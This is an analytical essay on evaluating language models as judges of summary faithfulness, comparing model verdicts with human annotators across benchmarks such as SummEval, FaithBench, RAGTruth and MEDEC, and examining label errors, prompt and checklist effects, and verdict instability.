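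Among the 640 items in the four datasets, the label alone was wrong on 84 and the models alone were wrong on 98. If the two kinds of mistake were unrelated, a rough guess is that both were wrong on about 19 others. That would raise the label error rate from 13% to 16% and lower the models' accuracy from the 85% that the corrected labels suggest to about 82%.

Nineteen is probably too low. Faults that are hard for a person to notice are often hard for a model too, so a review of disagreements misses the errors they share and can't confirm the remaining labels. The correction also favours the models used to select items for review, because it removes the label errors that lower their scores and keeps the ones that raise them. Laban and colleagues gave a similar reason for building a new benchmark instead of repairing AggreFact.

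### Reviewers who saw the models' reasons

Atasoy and colleagues ran a newer version of the same exercise, and the original labels fared worse. They asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two small models from 2025, to check every summary in SummEval and QAGS-C with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Each model had to give a reason and either quote the first unsupported words it found or answer "none". The original label and the two models' verdicts did not all agree on 41 QAGS-C summaries and 242 SummEval summaries. Two of the researchers then adjudicated all 41 and the first 100 of the 242.

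When both models contradicted the original label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 71% of the QAGS-C cases (15 of 21) and 87% of the SummEval cases (55 of 63). On QAGS-C, where the adjudicators reviewed every disagreement, the new labels raised Gemini's accuracy from 87.7% to 96.2% and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0% to 90.2%.

There are good reasons to discount those percentages. The adjudicators saw the original label and both models' reasons and quotations before deciding. For a definition of a hallucination they had only the one line in the models' prompt, which calls it information that the article does not support, and beyond that they relied on their own understanding of the term. Splitting the cases by what the models had claimed shows a striking pattern:

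| What both models said, against the label | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| The summary has an unsupported detail | Upheld in 9 of 10 | Upheld in 34 of 34 |
| The summary is fine | Upheld in 6 of 11 | Upheld in 21 of 29 |

The adjudicators agreed with the models in 43 of the 44 cases where the models jointly called a summary inconsistent, but in only 27 of the 40 where they jointly called it consistent. One explanation is that a reader can easily look for a quoted phrase in the article, but can't quickly check that a whole summary contains no errors. If so, the 34 SummEval cases are impressive, because all three experts had given those summaries a perfect 5. The other explanation is that a fluent argument for inconsistency persuades people to object to phrasing they would otherwise have accepted. Atasoy and colleagues note a general tendency to favour the inconsistent verdict whenever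 there was any sign of inconsistency. The study can't separate the two explanations because it had no group of adjudicators who worked without the models' reasons.

The tie-break also favored the models. If the adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, the final label was decided by a vote among the original label, the two models and the two adjudicators. When the models agreed with each other, one adjudicator sided with them, so their label always won three to two.

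This can't account for the whole result. The adjudicators' first independent verdicts differed on only 5 of the 41 summaries and 17 of the 100. Even if they later decided all of these in favor of two agreeing models, both adjudicators would still have sided with the models from the start in at least 38 of the 63 SummEval cases and 10 of the 21 from QAGS-C. That would make the figures 60% and 48%, much closer to the 46% that Nahum and colleagues found with blind reviewers and older models.

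When only one model disagreed with the label, it was right less often if it had judged the summary consistent. GPT-5 Mini disagreed with both the label and Gemini on 22 summaries. The adjudicators agreed with it on all three summaries it had judged inconsistent, but on only one of the 19 it had judged consistent.

### One bad sentence among several good ones

The rule that a single unsupported sentence fails a summary is tiring to apply, because annotators have to check every sentence, including the ones that look fine. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspected that people often judge the summary as a whole instead and pass it when most of it is supported.

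Most benchmarks keep only one human label per summary, so the researchers had no sentence-by-sentence human verdicts to test this with. Instead, they had five small open models mark every sentence as supported (1) or unsupported (0), and combined the marks in two ways. The *minimum* follows the strict rule, since a single 0 makes the whole summary 0. The *mean* gives partial credit, so a three-sentence summary with one bad sentence gets 0.67. They then measured which correlated better with the human label. If people apply the strict rule and the models are accurate enough, it should be the minimum.

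The mean gave a higher correlation than the minimum for all five models on HaluEval and AggreFact-Other, and for three of the five on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm. For Qwen3-32B, the most accurate of the five, the correlation rose from 0.39 with the minimum to 0.47 with the mean on HaluEval, but only from 0.40 to 0.41 on DiverSumm.

The accuracy condition matters because one wrong sentence score can change a summary's minimum. A model that errs on 14% of sentences will pass a flawless eight-sentence summary only about 30% of the time, so its minimum would be a poor match for even a perfect annotator. Zhang and colleagues calculated how much error the comparison can tolerate on each benchmark, and estimated the models' real error rates by labelling 25 summaries from each by hand. For AggreFact-CNN the limit is 17.5%. The estimates for the five models run from 12% to 16%, but the upper ends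 of their confidence intervals run from 22% to 26%, which contradicts the paper's statement that the intervals fall below the limit. On AggreFact-Other the estimates rest on 28 usable sentences, because more than half of those sampled were fragments or unclear.

HaluEval has no such limit and contains 20,000 items, so statistically it is the strongest case, but it provides little evidence about annotators. Its 10,000 "faithful" items are reference summaries that came with the news articles and were presumed to be faithful. Some contain leftover website text that the article doesn't support. This is a problem with HaluEval's labels, but it isn't evidence that a person read the summary and misjudged it.

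The hand checks are more convincing. The researchers looked for summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models had flagged the same sentence. They then reread those sentences against the source.

| Benchmark | Faithful-labelled summaries that all five models flagged | Flagged sentences confirmed as unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 |
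| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 |

People also miss errors when they label each sentence separately, as they did for two other datasets, TofuEval and MSumBench. The researchers had a model break these sentences into smaller claims. All five judges flagged at least one claim in 13.9% of the TofuEval sentences that people had passed and in 9.8% of those from MSumBench. The researchers inspected ten from each dataset and confirmed errors in four from TofuEval and five from MSumBench. Some were small errors that a strict annotator is supposed to catch. One sentence cited Resolution 20-0386 instead of 21-0386. Another reported that a resolution passed unanimously, when the source recorded only that "the ayes have it". A third reported an increase of 40%, when the sales-tax collection rate had risen from 32% to 40%.

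"Averaging" may not be the right word for this, because it suggests that people see the bad sentence and forgive it. An annotator who follows the strict rule but notices each bad sentence only 60% of the time would fail 60% of summaries with one bad sentence and 94% of those with three, so those labels would also track the proportion of bad sentences. Correlations can't show whether annotators tolerate errors or miss them, and the remedies are different. Clearer instructions would help if annotators tolerate errors, while shorter units to check or a second reader would help if they miss them.

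Either way, a model that applies the strict rule correctly will lose points on summaries with one small fault, while a model that judges by general impression will gain them.

### A stricter meaning of "as good as a human annotator"

Papers often support the claim that a model can replace annotators by quoting its accuracy or its kappa, without saying how high is high enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that ends in a yes or a no. The question they ask is whether the model represents a group of annotators at least as well as one of its own members does. It works like this:

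1. At least three people label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them, and the model labels them too.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each item, the researcher compares the model's answer with the answers of the remaining people, and does the same for the person set aside.
3. The researcher counts how often the model was at least as close to the group as that person was, and how often the person was at least as close as the model. Ties count for both.
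4. A paired t-test checks whether the model's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance, written ε. The allowance reflects the fact that people cost more. The suggested values are 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. The researcher repeats this for each person and applies a correction for running several tests, since each one is another chance of a lucky win.
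6. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose a model and an expert are compared on 100 items. They tie on 80, the expert is closer to the other annotators on 12, and the model is closer on 8. Counting ties for both, the expert's share is 92% and the model's is 88%. With an allowance of 0.2, the model comfortably beats this expert in the test (p is about 0.0003), even though the expert did better. With an allowance of 0.1, the result is not significant (p is about 0.09). The test is stricter than quoting a kappa because it requires statistical evidence against each person separately. But it treats a model as "as good as" an expert if the model is not worse by more than the allowance, and 20 points is a generous allowance when faults are rare.

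Calderon and colleagues applied their test to the consistency scores in SummEval, where three experts rated 1,600 summaries. They used an allowance of 0.2. The models dated from 2024 and were given no worked examples.

| Model | Summaries it gave a 5 | Correlation with the experts | At least as close to the group as an expert | Experts beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18% | 0.59 | 32% | 0 of 3 |
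| GPT-4o mini | 31% | 0.53 | 46% | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 0.62 | 44% | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | 0.54 | 51% | 0 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 58% | 0.52 | 68% | 0 of 3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 97% | 0.10 | 87% | 3 of 3 |

Mistral was the only model to pass, even though its scores had almost no correlation with the experts' scores. The experts gave a 5 to 89% of the summaries and Mistral gave a 5 to nearly all of them, so it tied with the experts on most items without telling good summaries from bad. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and suggest weighting each item by how rare its majority score is. An item on which the other experts agreed on a 2, which happens about 7% of the time, would then count roughly thirteen times as much as one on which they agreed on a 5.

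The failures are also hard to interpret. GPT-4o gave 44% of the summaries a 4, a score the experts almost never used, and the test counts a 4 as worse than a 5 even if both mean "no real problem". When the researchers put four scored examples in the prompt, the share of 5s rose from 34% to 66% for GPT-4o and from 39% to 80% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, so much of the original gap evidently came from how the models used the scale. The results show that the models could not simply replace an expert on that panel, but they are much weaker evidence of which models could find a wrong word.

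Errors in the human labels also affect this test, because it uses the other annotators as its reference. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no questions, the ideal model under the test always predicts the majority vote. A model that finds a fault all three experts missed loses that item to each of them. For claims that a model *outperforms* people, they recommend comparing both with an independent answer key and setting the allowance to zero. They also warn against averaging the human scores. If a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20, the model beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people.

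## How instructions and answer format change the model's verdict

Adding four scored examples to the prompt changed how GPT-4o used the rating scale on the SummEval summaries. A model's score therefore also depends on what researchers tell it to check, what form of answer they ask for, and how they turn that answer into "consistent" or "inconsistent".

### From prompt to label

With the simplest prompt, the judge receives the source and the text and returns a pass or a fail, with no instruction on how strict to be. Other prompts require a rating, so the researcher has to choose the lowest rating that counts as a pass. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes two prompts for rating a summary's consistency from 1 to 5, where 5 means perfectly consistent and 4 means mostly accurate. The bridge summary in which repairs must "finish" before winter has one wrong word in forty, so a judge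 could detect the error and still reasonably give the summary a 4. If a 4 counts as a pass, the benchmark would record a miss even though the judge detected the error.

Requiring a 5 solves that problem, but some models rarely give top marks. Asgari and colleagues had three Claude models rate security reports on invented cloud systems from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. Some of the reports contained planted errors. When only 5s counted as a pass, Haiku 5.5 passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 5.5 passed 56.2% and Opus 5.5 passed 79.2%. With a checklist that the researchers had written for each system, each model passed at least 95.8% of the correct reports.

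The pass mark mattered just as much for the flawed reports. Of those that left out one of the security problems, Sonnet 5.5 passed 95.8% when the pass mark was 3, 58.3% when it was 4, and none when it was 5, so changing the pass mark alone raised its detection rate from about 4% to 100%.

A checklist replaces the rating with several yes/no questions, so the researcher needs a rule for combining the answers. Usually the text passes only if every answer is yes. Under that rule, 5.6% of the correct security reports passed one checklist written by a model. When Asgari and colleagues kept the judge's answers but allowed one "no" per report, 69.4% passed. The looser rule can miss subtle faults, since a single wrong word may fail only one check.

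### More checks, fewer passes

Asgari and colleagues also tested checklists on texts with human labels. They took 160 responses from RAGTruth, a collection of responses that language models wrote from supplied documents, in which annotators marked the unsupported parts. Half the sample were answers to questions and half were news summaries, and annotators had found no unsupported content in half of each. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote ten general checks in order of importance, such as whether all numbers and names match the source. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then judged every response with no checklist, with the first three checks, with the first six and with all ten. The researchers repeated the test on the 146 SummEdits summaries described earlier, with a similar list. The figures are averages of two runs.

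| Instructions | RAGTruth: faithful passed | RAGTruth: flawed flagged | RAGTruth: balanced accuracy | SummEdits: consistent passed | SummEdits: inconsistent flagged | SummEdits: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 80.6% | 88.1% | 84.4% | 91.1% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| 3 checks | 77.5% | 92.5% | 85.0% | 86.3% | 77.4% | 81.9% |
| 6 checks | 55.6% | 96.2% | 75.9% | 79.5% | 80.8% | 80.2% |
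| 10 checks | 41.2% | 95.0% | 68.1% | 76.7% | 83.6% | 80.2% |

On RAGTruth, the full checklist halved the share of faithful responses that passed and raised the detection rate by only seven points. The first three checks produced more than half of that gain and lowered the pass rate for faithful responses by just three points. The slight drop in detection between six and ten checks must come from variation between runs, because a response that fails one check still fails when more are added. The tradeoff was milder on SummEdits, where the pass rate fell by about 14 points and detection rose by eight.

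Part of the explanation is simple multiplication. Suppose each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of sound texts, and the mistakes are independent. A sound text has to survive all ten:

share of sound texts passed = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

Each check seems acceptable on its own, but together they reject 40% of sound texts. On the security reports, multiplying the checks' individual pass rates predicted the overall pass rate to within two percentage points.

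Another cause of the RAGTruth result is that the checks ruled out light inference that the annotators had allowed. Answering a question from several passages usually takes some inference of this kind. Only 33.8% of the faithful answers to questions passed all ten checks, so about 26 of 40 failed. Of these, 21 or 22 failed the check against inferences and generalisations that go beyond what the source directly supports, and 15 to 17 failed the check against merging separate passages into a new claim.

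One of the questions was why Oracle had two chief executives. The supplied passages reported that Larry Ellison had stepped down and that Safra Catz and Mark Hurd would share his job. One response said that Oracle had two chief executives *because* Ellison stepped down, and the annotators accepted it. Sonnet 5.5 also passed it without a checklist, but failed it on two of the ten checks when using one. Asgari and colleagues treat this as an error caused by the checklist. But the checklist set a stricter standard than the annotators used, and a strict reader could also fail the response, since Ellison's departure explains the vacancy but not why two people filled it.

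Sonnet 5.5 also passed more of the faithful responses when the same ten checks appeared as one paragraph and it gave a single verdict (75.0%) than when it answered each check separately (41.2%). A judge giving one overall verdict can treat a borderline inference as minor, but when every check must pass, a single "no" fails the response.

Labelled examples corrected much of the excess strictness, but a later revision without labels brought most of it back. Asgari and colleagues showed Opus 5.5 how annotators had labelled 48 of the responses and asked it to revise the checklist to match. Among responses to other documents, the pass rate for faithful ones rose from 42.9% to 71.4%, while the detection rate barely changed (91.1% to 89.3%). They then asked Opus 5.5 to review the revised checklist for gaps and ambiguities without showing it labels. It removed an allowance for slips in minor details,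 among other changes, and the pass rate fell to 46.4%.

All the judges in these experiments were Claude models. The samples are small, so differences of a few points may be due to chance, but the fall from 80.6% to 41.2% is far too large for that. In each of the two runs, around 30 faithful responses that passed without a checklist failed with the ten checks, and none changed from fail to pass.

### Right verdict, wrong reason

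A benchmark that collects only verdicts counts any rejection of a flawed text as a successful detection, even if the judge's reason is wrong. For example, a judge might reject the bridge summary containing "finish" because it finds no support for the claim that the council voted "narrowly". The council voted five to four, which is narrow, so the objection is wrong and the judge has missed the real error.

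In 2023, Laban and colleagues asked sixteen models to explain their verdicts on the FactCC sentences. Annotators graded more than 3,600 of the explanations without knowing which model had written them. Only GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and Google's Bard correctly explained the inconsistency more than half the time, and nine models did so less than 10% of the time.

One of the altered sentences called the television presenter Mary Berry "he". Claude 1.3 noticed the pronoun but also objected to a statement about her loyalty to the BBC that the article supported. Alpaca-13B, a small open model, wrongly said that the article never mentions her announcement that she was leaving the show. Both models gave the right verdict despite the errors in their explanations.

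A model's verdict accuracy was also a poor guide to the quality of its explanations. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy was five to ten points higher than Claude 1.3's, but it gave only about half as many correct explanations. Some of the weaker models answered "No" without explaining why, so part of the failure was that they could not follow instructions, which newer models do much better.

In another test, Laban and colleagues told the models to flag only one kind of error, such as a wrong date. Every sentence contained an error, and a fifth contained the requested kind. A model that flagged everything would be right 20% of the time. GPT-4 was right between 20% and 31% of the time, depending on the kind of error, so it mostly ignored the restriction.

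*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder test. Its benchmark, FINAL, contains 1,405 news summaries and written descriptions of their 2,131 known errors. A model has to list every error it finds, and GPT-4o then matches that list against the known errors. Human checks on a sample found the matching reliable. *Recall* is the share of known errors that the model found, and *precision* is the share of its reported errors that matched known ones. F1 combines the two into one score, which is low if either is low.

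| Model, reasoning step by step | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The best of these 2024 models, Claude, missed a third of the known errors, and a third of the errors it reported weren't on the list. The benchmark has no human baseline, but the way the researchers built the list gives a rough idea of what people miss. They started from explanations that annotators had written for an older dataset, corrected them and added other errors they noticed, which gave 1,627 errors. Reviewing a language model's suggestions then raised the total to 2,131, so people working without a model had missed roughly a quarter of the errors now on the list. This suggests that finding every error is hard for people too, though the figure can't be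 fairly compared with Claude's because the original annotators were explaining what was wrong with a summary and hadn't been asked for a complete list.

The instructions also had a large effect here. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed errors straight away, it found only 26% of them, with a precision of 0.78. When it reasoned first, its recall rose to 67%. Recall fell to 51% when it had to give a yes/no verdict first and then list errors only for the summaries it had rejected. All four models were more cautious when asked for a verdict than when asked for a list. Counting any summary with at least one listed error as rejected caught more of the flawed summaries than asking the yes/no question directly, but also produced more false alarms.

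The errors that all four models missed most often were added details that happened to be true. For example, an article might say that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, and the summary might correctly name the asteroid as Ryugu. The bridge summary that blames decades of heavy traffic has the same kind of error. To test whether the models' own knowledge was the problem, annotators took errors of this kind that GPT-4o had missed and replaced the true detail with a false one, such as a different asteroid. GPT-4o then caught 88.1% of them. It might have caught a few of the originals on a second attempt, but a change that large is strong evidence that the model was partly checking whether the detail was true instead of whether the source supported it.

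The models also reported many errors that didn't exist. Often they had failed to make a simple deduction from the source, or had flagged an omission even though the instructions were to check only what the summary said. If a model rejects a flawed summary because of an omission, its verdict counts as correct even though its reason is invalid under those instructions.

### Asking the same judge twice

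A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how much. The same model can therefore give different verdicts on the same text. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each on the roughly 5,200 summaries in the *SummaC* test set, with the same prompt and settings. They measured agreement between the runs with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

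| Model | Agreement between runs | Balanced accuracy, single run | Majority of three runs | Randomness off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (smaller distilled version) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

If a judge flags half of the summaries, an alpha of 0.79 means that two runs disagree on about one summary in ten, and an alpha of 0.33 means about one in three. Overall accuracy can stay steady even when individual verdicts change. Qwen3's accuracy varied little between runs (a standard deviation of 0.3 points) because about as many verdicts changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

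Turning off randomness removed the disagreement between runs but made all three models slightly less accurate than an average single run. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy by one to two and a half points. Neither worked examples nor an instruction to think step by step made the verdicts noticeably more repeatable.

The prompt in this study listed missing key points as a type of inconsistency. On any dataset whose labels cover only what a summary says, a model that follows this prompt will flag some faithful but incomplete summaries that are labeled consistent. The accuracy figures may therefore be too low, though this doesn't affect the agreement between runs.

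More recent tests of commercial models found the same pattern, mostly in judges that compare two answers. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, reran GPT-4.1 at temperature zero on 500 pairs of answers. The overall score moved by about one point, but the verdict (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of the pairs. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a Claude Haiku judge changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs at temperature zero, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. On close calls, the rate was about 40%. Choosing between two good answers may be less clear-cut than checking one against a source, so these rates don't carry over directly to consistency checking. When Asgari and colleagues reran their security checklists, at most 3.2% of the individual answers changed.

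Repeated runs probably help more with subtle faults than with obvious ones, because subtle faults are likely to be close calls for a judge. Three runs may not be enough, though. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), another study of judges comparing answers, estimates that it takes eleven runs on average before the majority verdict has a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict from fifty runs. Repetition also can't correct a judge that is wrong in the same way every time. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found this in essay marking, where the models gave steady scores that were consistently too harsh or too lenient.

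There is little human data to compare with these figures. Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that the benchmarks they used record how often different annotators agree, but not how often one annotator would give the same label twice.

### Showing the judge annotated answers

Another way to convey a standard is to show the judge how people have applied it. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) introduced FaithJudge, a method that shows the judge how people assessed other answers to the same source. Several of the researchers worked at Vectara, a company that ranks language models by how often they add unsupported content.

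One test used FaithBench, a set of deliberately difficult summaries in which ten different models each summarized every article. To judge one summary, the judging model received the article, that summary and the other nine summaries with the annotators' notes. The notes mark the unsupported words, point to the relevant part of the article and indicate how serious the problem is.

With ordinary prompts, the best balanced accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini was 68.8%. With the annotated summaries, it reached 84.0%, flagging 81% of the clearly flawed summaries and 13% of the consistent ones. GPT-4o improved from 65.9% to 79.5%, but the small Llama 3.1 8B didn't improve. These scores exclude summaries whose only problems the annotators considered harmless or debatable. On RAGTruth, which is easier, o3-mini gained about four points on answers to questions, five on news summaries and ten on descriptions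 of businesses written from structured data.

Adding more annotated summaries mainly raised the detection rate, with a slight increase in false alarms. The notes may help by showing where an article is easy to misread and how strict the annotators were, or the judge may be matching errors already marked in another summary. The study doesn't separate these explanations, but the second would make the task much easier than checking a summary from scratch. In *Rating Roulette*, ten worked examples left Qwen3's accuracy at 80.6%. This hints that general examples help less than notes on the same source, although the models and datasets were different.

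FaithJudge suits a benchmark that reuses the same articles to test new models. It can't be used on a new document until someone has annotated several summaries of it. Because it relies on these annotations, its 84% isn't comparable to the score of a person who has only the article and one summary.

### What one accuracy figure measures

Tamber and colleagues also tested the same models with three ordinary prompts from earlier work. One asks the judge to verify a list of separate claims, one comes from *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, and one asks for step-by-step reasoning about the whole summary. These are the balanced accuracies on the meeting summaries in TofuEval:

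| Judge | List of claims | FACTS Grounding | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 76.3% | 81.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 69.2% | 68.8% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| o3-mini | 69.2% | 69.2% | 75.6% |

GPT-4o beat Qwen by more than seven points with the FACTS Grounding prompt, but Qwen was slightly ahead with the step-by-step prompt. Averages across datasets are steadier, and GPT-4o had the highest average of the prompted models across four datasets under all three prompts. Most papers use only one prompt, however, and a poor choice can sharply lower a model's score. In the 2023 FactCC test, GPT-4 averaged 91.3% with plain instructions but 66.3% when the prompt told it to act as a journalist checking a text before publication. Only 25 of those 150 sentences were correct, so each false alarm lowered the score by two points, but a 25-point drop is still substantial.

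A published accuracy figure therefore measures how often one model, with one prompt, one answer format and one pass rule, agreed with the labels of one dataset, often in a single run. The model might score higher with better instructions, and it might give a different verdict if asked again later. Even when its verdict matches the label, it may not have found the actual fault.

Instructions can greatly affect how a model compares with people. Changing only the checklist moved Sonnet 5.5's balanced accuracy on the same RAGTruth responses between 68.1% and 85.0%, a range twice the gap between GPT-4 and people on SummEdits. People depend on instructions too, but the SummEdits annotators had practised beforehand, while GPT-4 got one short prompt. If a model scores below people under those conditions, part of the reason may be that it hasn't learned the annotators' conventions, which a few dozen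 labelled examples could teach it.

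## Errors that models make in real summaries and notes

Researchers created the errors in SummEdits by asking a model to alter correct summaries. When a model summarises a document in ordinary use, nobody knows in advance where the errors are. People have to find them before they can be used as a test, so the accuracy of the reference labels depends on how well those people find errors.

### Summaries that divided the detectors

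FaithBench, on which Tamber and colleagues tested FaithJudge, contains unplanned errors of this kind. Bao, Li and colleagues (*FaithBench*, 2024) built it from the summaries behind Vectara's ranking of language models. They chose ten mostly smaller and cheaper models from eight families and used the summaries all ten had written of the same passages. Some passages were designed to cause errors, including ones that combine facts about two unrelated people in the same profession so that a model might confuse them.

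Five automatic detectors then checked the summaries: GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo acting as judges, and three smaller specialised programs. Bao and colleagues saw little value in paying people to label errors that software already finds, so they kept only passages where the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. They then dropped passages with problems such as stray image captions, which left 66 passages and 660 summaries.

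Eleven annotators labelled them, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, the usual name for unsupported content. At least two people read each summary, marked every suspect phrase, gave it a label and explained why. The labels go beyond consistent and inconsistent, as these examples based on the bridge story show:

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted, intrinsic | The passage contradicts it | Repairs must "finish" before winter |
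| Unwanted, extrinsic | The passage doesn't support or imply it, and it isn't true | An invented date for the bridge's opening |
| Benign | The passage doesn't support it, but general knowledge or logic does, and readers would accept it | "Lorries, which are heavier than cars" |
| Questionable | Reasonable people disagree about whether it is an error | The council voted "because of" the cracks |

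Even specialists found this hard. When they worked alone, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. They then discussed their differences and were encouraged to keep their judgments if they were confident. Afterwards, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 for the two clear-cut labels, "consistent" and "unwanted", but only 0.58 when "questionable" was included as a third category. Because the final labels followed group discussion, a single expert would probably have scored well below 100% against them.

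The best detector, GPT-4-Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of only 57.7%. GPT-4o scored 56.3%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 44.9%, which is worse than guessing. Bao and colleagues wrote in their 2024 abstract that even the best detectors were near 50%, but changed this to "most" detectors when they published the paper in 2025.

Much of this follows from how the summaries were selected. Suppose two detectors each judge 90% of 1,000 summaries correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 180. Because the verdicts are yes-or-no, exactly one detector is right each time they disagree, so a benchmark made of those 180 summaries would score both at 50%. It would also leave out the 810 summaries that both judged correctly. The effect is weaker with five such detectors. Each will be right on about 76% of the summaries on which they disagree at all, and on 58% of those that split them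 three to two.

Selection can't explain all of the low scores, because the contested summaries are evidently hard for detectors in general. Seven of the twelve detectors were not used to choose the summaries, and they averaged 53.7%, only slightly above the 51.5% average of the five that were. Some of the seven are close relatives of the five and probably share their weaknesses, but the three versions of MiniCheck, a specialised program from another team, also scored between 50.5% and 55.0%.

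Bao and colleagues also counted a summary as flawed only if it contained something unwanted or questionable, so summaries with only benign additions counted as sound. Most benchmarks require a judge to flag true but unsupported details, but on FaithBench this counts as a false alarm if the summary has no worse problem. This could matter a lot for some models' summaries. A benign addition was the worst problem in 21% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

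However, GPT-4o's main problem was that it passed most of the flawed summaries, not that it was too strict. About two-thirds of the summaries counted as flawed, so its balanced accuracy and average F1 score (40.8%) imply that it flagged about 17% of the flawed summaries and 4% of the others.

GPT-4o scored nearly ten points higher with ordinary prompts in a later test by Tamber and colleagues, which left out the arguable cases and used different prompts. This suggests that those cases and a poor prompt had lowered its first score, so the gain doesn't mean that the model had improved.

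FaithBench also can't show how often models make errors in general. An unwanted error appeared in 39% of GPT-4o's summaries and 74% of those by Command-R, the worst of the ten models. But the passages were chosen because their summaries were contested, and some were designed to cause mistakes. Each rate is also based on only about sixty summaries. The order of the models is more informative, and it broadly matches Vectara's ranking.

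### People and models against a separate answer key

FaithBench scores detectors against people's labels, so it can't show whether people or models are better at detecting errors. That would require scoring both against labels that neither supplied.

*Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares human annotators and GPT-4o as judges of notes at Airbnb, where a model writes notes on conversations between customers and support agents. For 522 cases, an expert auditor decided whether the notes covered the customer's problem, recorded what the agent had promised, and were true to the conversation. Human annotators answered the same questions in three passes, and their majority answer counted. GPT-4o also answered them, with its randomness turned off.

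| Fault in the notes | GPT-4o: recall | GPT-4o: precision | People: recall | People: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's problem left out | 59% | 94% | 63% | 65% |
| Agent's promise left out | 58% | 39% | 33% | 33% |
| Untrue statement | 73% | 41% | 46% | 33% |

GPT-4o was ahead on five of these six measures. Only the last row is about faithfulness, since the first two concern omissions.

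The percentages in that row fit a set with only 22 untruthful notes. GPT-4o would have found 16 of them and raised 23 false alarms, while people would have found 10 and raised 20 false alarms. That gives a balanced accuracy of roughly 84% for GPT-4o and 70% for people. The paper's plain accuracy figures are much closer, at 93.5% and 92.9%, because so few notes were untruthful. Marking every note as truthful would have given a higher plain accuracy than either, about 95%.

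This is good evidence that GPT-4o could match ordinary annotators at this task, but weaker evidence that it was better. Its lead on untruthful notes was only six notes, which could be chance. One auditor set all the labels, and nobody measured how often a second auditor would have agreed. The majority vote may also have lowered the annotators' scores by discarding faults that only one pass caught. The wording of the guidelines also differed, although Wu and colleagues state that both sides followed the same ones. Only GPT-4o's prompt listed cases that don't count as a promise, such as something the agent does during the conversation.

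Doctors did better than models on MEDEC (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of clinical notes with planted errors. Because the errors are planted, the answer key doesn't depend on anyone noticing them, but the benchmark doesn't show what models get wrong when they write notes themselves.

Of the 925 test notes, 51% contain one error each. Most of the notes come from medical exam questions, and annotators wrote the correct answer into one version of such a note and a wrong answer into another. One of these notes describes a newborn with a broken collarbone, and the correct treatment is to pin the baby's sleeve to the shirt. The rest are real hospital notes in which medical students replaced a term with a similar but wrong one. Each of those errors had to contradict at least two other parts of the note.

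Two doctors reviewed 569 of the notes without seeing the answers, while the models reviewed all 925. Neither the doctors nor the models had a separate source to check against, so they had to rely on medical knowledge and the rest of the note.

| Judge | Right about whether the note has an error | Right about which sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 79.6% | 65.9% |
| Doctor 2 | 71.6% | 66.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 65.6% |
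| o1-mini | 69.1% | 59.7% |
| o1-preview | 67.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.1% | 35.4% |

Ben Abacha and colleagues conclude that doctors still outperform the models, which is clearly true of the first doctor's verdicts. The second doctor's verdicts scored only 1.4 points higher than Claude's, a difference well within the margin of error and smaller than the gap between the two doctors. Claude was also practically level with both doctors at finding the faulty sentence.

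The second column also shows that people can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In about one note in seven, the first doctor correctly, or apparently correctly, reported an error but picked the wrong sentence. Claude did the same in about one note in twenty.

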